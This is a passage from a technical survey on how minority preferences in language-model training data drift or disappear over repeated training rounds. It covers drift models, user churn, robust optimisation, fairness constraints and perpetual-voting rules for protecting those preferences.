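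*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that for a simple model of word frequencies this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process. Geneticists use it to describe how gene variants spread or die out in a finite population when none has an advantage. The expected share of blunt responses never changes, its variance after one round is $a(1-a)/N$, and the chance that the sample contains none is $(1-a)^N$.

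Let $H$ be the probability that two randomly chosen responses are of different kinds. Two responses from the new model trace back to the same sampled response with probability $1/N$, and then they can't differ. Variety therefore shrinks on average by a constant factor:

$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^t$$

| Samples per round, $N$ | Rounds until variety halves | Variety lost after 15 rounds | Chance that a 5% minority vanishes in the first round |
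|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.5 | 54% | 36% |
| 100 | 69 | 14% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 693 | 1.5% | practically 0 |

One kind of response eventually replaces the other. Since the expected share stays at 5%, blunt answers take over in 5% of runs and disappear in the other 95%. By a standard approximation, a run takes about 0.4$N$ rounds on average to reach one of these outcomes, or 400 rounds with 1,000 samples. The average across many separate runs would be 5% blunt answers after every round, and would show no sign of unfairness.

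For a broad preference in a large project, drift hardly matters. Over 15 versions, Meta's character model would lose about 1.5% of its variety to drift at 1,000 samples per round. But $N$ counts only the samples that train the model on the kind of answer in question, and these may be far fewer than the whole dataset. A preference that depends on a few dozen prompts, such as those in a rarely used language or about an unusual religious practice, could fall in the top row of the table.

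Drift also builds up only when each model's output sets the next model's target. If annotators set the target afresh in every round, as in the group model of curation with very large pools and no leakage, a round that happens to produce 3% blunt answers doesn't change the next round's target of 5%. The exception is a sample with no blunt answers, because the next model then produces none for annotators to select.

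### Slowing or stopping drift

Keeping some of the old data helps because each round then changes less. According to Riis, if each round replaces only a tenth of the text and draws the same number of new samples, the variance of each step falls to a hundredth of what it would be with full replacement. Using larger samples each round also helps. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training as a random walk whose steps get smaller as the samples get larger. By the formula for $H$, a developer who starts with 20 samples and doubles the number every round keeps about 90% of the original variety forever, while adding 20 more each round only slows the decline.

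Outside data changes the long-run result even in small amounts, as Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, points out. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, calculates how much is enough. If each round adds $m$ responses from a fixed real source to a much larger sample of model outputs, variety settles at about

$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

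of the source's variety. One real response per round preserves two-thirds of it, and ten preserve 95%. The size of the rest of the sample drops out, because a larger sample dilutes the real responses but slows the drift by the same factor. This differs from the anchor floor under curation, which depends on the share α of original data, because selection keeps pushing in the same direction however large the sample is.

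Preserving overall variety doesn't guarantee that a particular rare preference survives. Twenty real responses per round include one example of a 5% preference on average, but about 36% of rounds include none. Preserving a response found once in 10,000 takes around 10,000 real samples per round. The data also have to cover the right subject. When Gilestro simulated ten topics, spending the whole budget on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same budget over all ten preserved 7%. Adding a large amount of general human writing might therefore do little to preserve blunt advice about business plans.

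Trained networks don't copy exactly, so these figures are a baseline. In Gilestro's tests, two networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, because they also gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. Without real data, it went from 30 kinds of image to one within 15 rounds, but with about 10% real data it kept all 30.

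Filling a quota is simpler if the developer can recognise which responses suit each group. Choosing exactly 50 blunt responses out of 1,000 in every round removes the chance variation from the training data.

### When badly served people leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied users who can leave. A product that serves a group badly loses members of that group, so the next round has less of their data, and the retrained model serves the remaining members worse. Let $u_k$ be the number of users from group $k$, $L_k$ their average loss (a measure of how badly the model serves them), and $b_k$ the number of newcomers per round. Then

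$$u_k(t+1)=u_k(t)\,\nu\!\left(L_k(t)\right)+b_k$$

where ν, the share of users who stay, falls as the loss rises. After every round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average loss over the current users, so every user has equal weight.

In one of their examples, users want one of two values, which we can read as tones of voice, with −1 for blunt and 1 for encouraging. A user's loss $L$ is the squared distance between the model's tone and the one they want, and the share of users who stay is $e^{-L}$. The tone that minimises average loss is the average of users' preferences. If the two groups are the same size, the tone is 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays. Equal numbers of newcomers join each group, so the situation is fair and could in principle last forever.

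The balance is unstable, though. Suppose one group has a small surplus over its balanced size and the other has an equal shortfall. Ordinary departures shrink the surplus to 0.37 of its size. But the tone also shifts slightly towards the larger group, so more of its members stay, which adds back 0.74 of the original surplus. The imbalance therefore grows by 10% per round. If the minority starts at 40% of a user base of the balanced size, it falls to 28% after ten rounds and about 14.5% after 20, although both groups still receive equal numbers of newcomers.

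For $G$ groups with equal sizes and equal losses $L$, Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for this instability, provided that the loss function is strongly convex (curved enough to have a single clear minimum):

$$\rho>\frac{G\left(1-\nu(L)\right)}{-\nu'(L)}$$

The left side, ρ, measures how much a small change in the mix of users shifts the groups' losses. In a model with one parameter, it is the sum of the squared slopes of the groups' losses, divided by the curvature of the average loss. Here the slopes are −2 and 2 and the curvature is 2, so ρ is 4. The balance fails because this is greater than the right side, which is about 3.4. It would hold if users reacted less strongly to their losses.

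When the loss is the distance rather than its square, no retention function can make the balance stable. This is because the best tone is then the median preference, which jumps to the majority's favourite as soon as one group is larger. A chatbot trained with a small β behaves similarly, since a slight majority can decide nearly all of its answers.

Proportional output doesn't prevent the decline either. Suppose 30% of users want blunt answers, the model's share of blunt answers always equals the share of current users who want them, and a user's chance of staying for another round is 90% plus a tenth of the share of answers they like. In the first round, 93% of the minority and 97% of the majority stay. If nobody new joins, the minority falls to 20% of users after ten rounds and 11% after 20, and eventually disappears. This happens because users who get fewer answers they like are more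 likely to leave, and proportional output gives each member of the smaller group fewer of those answers.

### Training for the worst-served users

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation. The developer minimises the highest average loss across all user populations within a set distance of the current one, rather than the average loss for current users alone. If that distance is large enough, these populations include each group on its own, so the method limits every group's loss. Its aim is similar to that of MaxMin-RLHF, but it doesn't require sorting people into groups.

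In practice, the developer picks a threshold η and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\;\ell-\eta)^2\right]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Suppose 95% of users have a loss of 0.2 and 5% have a loss of 1. The majority accounts for about four-fifths of the ordinary average. With η at 0.5, its losses don't count at all, and training concentrates on the other 5% until the model serves them better.

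The method protects a group over time if its loss in each round stays low enough. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of newcomers, no group retains more than 90% of its users per round, and the developer wants the minority to stay above 5% of users. By Hashimoto and colleagues' formula, the minority must retain at least 80% of its users in every round.

The researchers tested robust training on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Crowd workers copied tweets using systems trained on different mixtures of the two, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. For the African-American English tweets, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%, with a slight fall for the Standard American English tweets. The researchers put these answers into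 the equation for $u_k$ to simulate what would happen over time. They did not observe whether users stayed or left over several rounds, and the workers were copying assigned tweets, not writing in their own dialect.

The method has several limits:

- The developer must assume a minimum size for the groups to protect, and smaller groups get no guarantee.
- The condition for long-run protection depends on how users react to losses, which is hard to verify.
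- High losses can also come from careless annotators or from people trying to manipulate the model. Robust training gives them extra weight, whereas the usual ways of cleaning data would remove them.

It can also keep a group's members without keeping the answers they prefer. As with MaxMin-RLHF, the best choice can be a compromise. In the example with two tones, the compromise is a tone of 0, however small the minority is. If people who like blunt answers can tolerate that tone, they may all stay while blunt answers disappear.

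*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe, 2022) extends the method to populations that change their behaviour in response to the model. It proves that repeated robust training settles on a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough to model changes. In simulations with groups of 80% and 20%, ordinary training also settled on a stable model, but its accuracy was 89% for the majority and 54% for the minority. Robust training nearly closed the gap, with accuracies of 69% and 67%, but lowered overall accuracy from 83% to 68%. The simulated people changed their features but didn't leave, so the results concern stable treatment of groups and don't show whether a minority would stay.

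### Fairness constraints that speed up the decline

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a developer imposes a standard fairness constraint at every step. The model accepts people whose scores reach a cutoff and rejects the rest, and people tend to leave if it often makes mistakes about their group. The paper considers three constraints: the same cutoff for both groups, the same acceptance rate, and the same rate of wrongly accepting unqualified people.

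Under each of these constraints, once one group's share of users starts to fall, it keeps falling at every later step. The constraint links the two groups' cutoffs but lets the developer choose where to set them. A developer who must equalise acceptance rates, for instance, can do so at a high level or a low one, and will choose the level with the lowest total loss, which favours the larger group. The smaller group then loses members, has less influence on the next choice, and gets an even worse cutoff.

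Without a fairness constraint, a developer who could set separate cutoffs would choose the best one for each group, and group sizes wouldn't matter. So in this model the constraint creates the feedback loop. The decline can be even faster if the decisions also gradually change the people in each group.

A steady flow of new users keeps the group from vanishing, but its final share can be small. If equal numbers join both groups, and one retains 90% of its users per step and the other 50%, the second ends up with 17% of all users. In Zhang, Tekin and colleagues' simulations, the disadvantaged group sometimes became a small minority even though it had more newcomers.

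A fourth constraint, equalising the groups' losses, worked because losses made people leave. Members then left both groups at the same rate, and the groups' relative sizes approached the ratio of newcomers. If people left because the model rejected them, equal losses wouldn't be enough. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues conclude that a developer needs to know why people leave before choosing a fairness constraint, and acknowledge that this knowledge is usually incomplete.

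### Perpetual voting

Rare preferences can survive in the long run without proportional treatment in each round. A group of friends who eat out every week can't split each meal 70/30 between two restaurants, but they can take turns. Perpetual voting, also called temporal voting, is the study of rules for such sequences of decisions. For each decision, voters say which options they approve of, and the rule picks one winner while taking past decisions into account.

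Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, analyse a simple rule, Perpetual PAV, which gives each voter a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1+s}$$

where $s$ is the number of past decisions whose winner the voter approved of. The option with the greatest total weight wins. Suppose seven voters always want encouraging answers and three always want blunt ones:

| Decision | Total weight for encouraging | Total weight for blunt | Winner |
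|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Encouraging |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 | Encouraging |
| 3 | 2.33 | 3 | Blunt |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.5 | Encouraging |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | Encouraging |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Blunt |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1 | Encouraging |
| 8 | 1.17 | 1 | Encouraging |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | Tie; say encouraging |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1 | Blunt |

The result is 7 to 3 whichever way the tie is broken. With fixed preferences like these, the rule matches the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate parliamentary seats. No single decision is proportional, and the minority gets nothing in seven of them, but across all ten it gets exactly its share.

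Taking turns lowers total satisfaction. Majority rule would satisfy 70% of the voters in every decision, while the 7 to 3 split satisfies 58% on average. For groups of 95% and 5%, the figures are 95% and 90.5%. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies this loss for more general proportionality rules.

### What the voting rules guarantee

Researchers judge these rules by axioms, properties a fair rule should have. In the table, the fair share of a group with fixed preferences is its share of the voters times the number of decisions.

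| Rule | At least the fair share, rounded down | At most the fair share, rounded up | Limit on losing streaks | Unanimous decisions don't affect later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | No | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual PAV | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perpetual Phragmén | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Perpetual Phragmén divides one unit of load among the winning option's supporters in each round, and picks the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest loads. Perpetual Consensus raises every voter's weight by 1 after each decision, then subtracts a total equal to the number of voters from the weights of the winner's supporters. After a unanimous decision, the two changes cancel out.

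The last two columns matter for chatbots because people agree about the answers to most questions. Suppose the ten voters above agree on 100 factual questions before they disagree about tone. Under Perpetual PAV, everybody enters the dispute with a weight of 1/101. The three who like blunt answers then lose 135 decisions before their first win, because each further win hardly changes the majority's weights. A longer period of agreement would cause a longer losing streak, so the rule puts no limit on how long a losing streak can be.

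With $n$ voters, Perpetual Phragmén guarantees that nobody goes $2n-1$ decisions in a row without a winner they approve of. Perpetual Reset, which adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win, lowers this to $2n-2$, but it isn't proportional. For 1,000 annotators, both limits are about 2,000 decisions. That is short compared with a dataset of several hundred thousand comparisons, although one approved winner in 2,000 is a weak guarantee by itself.

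*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies stronger guarantees for groups that don't agree on everything. Under proportional justified representation (PJR), if 20% of voters all approve a common option in half of the decisions, then at least 10% of all winners, rounded down, must each be approved by at least one member of that group. The guarantee covers every possible group, so nobody has to define the groups in advance. Perpetual Phragmén satisfies PJR while making decisions one at a time.

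Extended justified representation (EJR) is stricter, because it requires at least one member of the group to approve of that many winners. A rule that knows all the preferences beforehand can always satisfy EJR, but no rule that makes decisions as they arrive can. In *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025) define two even stronger axioms and show that, for each one, there is always a sequence of winners that satisfies it.

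Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, asked how many decisions in total can go against any one voter. If two people always disagree, one of them must lose at least half the time. But if conflicts are rare enough, a rule can keep everyone's losses to a vanishing fraction of the decisions. Their rule multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor after every loss and picks the option that raises the total weight least.

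Always helping the voter with the most losses does not ensure that minorities are protected in the long run. Even when every pair of voters conflicts at most once, this rule can leave someone dissatisfied in half of all decisions. The rule can ignore many people who are only slightly better off, so favoring the worst-off in each decision is not always the best way to protect them over many decisions.

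### Applying perpetual voting to training

A training version would use the rule to choose individual training examples, not to decide whole rounds. Under Perpetual PAV, a 5% minority first wins in the 19th or 20th decision. If each round counted as one decision, a project with 15 rounds would end before the minority won once. If each round instead included 10,000 decisions, each choosing one response from a pool, the minority would win about 500 of them, and a model that copied the winners accurately would give the minority's preferred answers about 5% of the time. Optimising the model for reward afterwards could undo this by increasing the majority's share of answers again.

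The closest existing experiment used the Moral Machine dataset, which contains people's judgments about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Chandak and colleagues trained a separate preference model for each country and used the models' preferences as votes on new dilemmas. When the countries' preferences differed enough, proportional voting rules satisfied them more equally than a single model trained on the same number of responses from every country. The experiment didn't train a new model on the winning decisions, so it didn't test the effect of repeated rounds.

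PJR doesn't require predefined groups, but the developer would need a record of which judgments came from the same person. A developer without such records might guess each person's group, but this is risky. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies a fairness correction for classifiers when some group labels are wrong. It proves that the correction doesn't increase bias if labelling errors are limited and, within each group, unrelated to the classifier's predictions. If either condition fails, the correction can increase bias.

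The record of past wins must also carry over from one round to the next, even as annotators come and go. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, point out that the usual rules treat absent voters as dissatisfied. Under Perpetual Consensus, their weight grows by 1 with every decision they miss. Under Perpetual Phragmén, they are assigned none of the load for those decisions. Both rules therefore give them too much influence when they return.

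In simulations with a majority of 14 voters and a minority of six, absences generally led to longer losing streaks. Shah and colleagues then trained a delegate for each voter, a small model that predicts from past votes what the person would approve of. With these delegates, results stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half of the decisions. The test favoured the delegates because the simulated voters chose by nearly the same kind of formula that the delegates were learning. A delegate also has no data on whether someone who left years ago still has the same tastes.

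### Protection against misreporting

Rules that compensate people for past losses reward them for pretending to have lost. In the example with 100 factual questions, the three voters who like blunt answers could refuse to approve the factual answers, and the votes of the other seven would still get those answers chosen. The three would then enter the dispute about tone with a weight of 1 each, against 1/101 for each of the other seven, and would win 43 decisions in a row instead of losing 135.

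Voters free-ride when they falsely oppose a popular option on one issue to gain more influence on others. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) finds that this is possible under almost all the rules it considers, but harder than it looks. Under rules that decide one issue at a time, free-riding can leave the voter worse off in later decisions, and predicting its effect requires knowing how everyone will vote on every issue.

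*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) proves that under Perpetual Phragmén, voters cannot improve the current decision for themselves by voting dishonestly. They can still lie now to gain influence later. No known rule both satisfies a meaningful proportionality axiom exactly and makes lying useless over the whole sequence. But the Serial Dictator rule is fully resistant to lying and falls short of proportional justified representation (PJR) by at most a constant number of decisions, which matters less as the number of decisions grows.

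Paid annotators may have little reason to lie if they never use the product. Misreporting is a more serious problem when users provide the feedback, especially if an organised group wants to change how the model answers political questions. Ordinary averaging is also vulnerable to misreporting. Feffer and colleagues found that if the majority and minority both report strategically, the majority wins every dispute whenever they settle into fixed strategies.

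### When per-round fairness is enough

A per-round condition protects a minority indefinitely if it refers to a fixed level. Suppose a developer requires every group to keep at least 95% of its previous output share. This sounds strict, but it allows a minority to fall from 5% to 1.1% in 30 rounds. Now suppose that no round may take a group below 3%, or reduce its share at all if it is already below 3%. In symbols,

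$$a_{t+1}\geq\min(a_t,\,0.03)$$

A group that starts at 5% then never falls below 3%, because each round passes the same guarantee on to the next.

Proportional output also protects the minority if the developer measures its share among a stable group of people rather than in the last model's output. Measuring it among current users works only if being in the minority doesn't make people leave faster, or if enough new minority users replace those who leave. In the earlier example of a 30% minority, suppose everyone's chance of staying were five percentage points lower and 30% of a steady flow of newcomers liked blunt answers. The minority would then settle at about 18% of users instead of disappearing. To keep it at 30%, the developer would have to make both groups equally likely to leave.

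Treating the worst-off group as well as possible in every round protects it in the long run if that treatment retains enough of its members each time. Protecting the group's share of the model's outputs also requires either that the developer count a compromise as a loss or that no acceptable compromise exist.

Finally, the minority's responses must remain available. With no leakage and pools large enough to contain every kind of answer, these responses disappear only if a round's training sample includes none of them. For a 5% minority whose share is reset to 5% in every round, about 180 independently chosen training examples per round keep the risk below 1% over 100 rounds.
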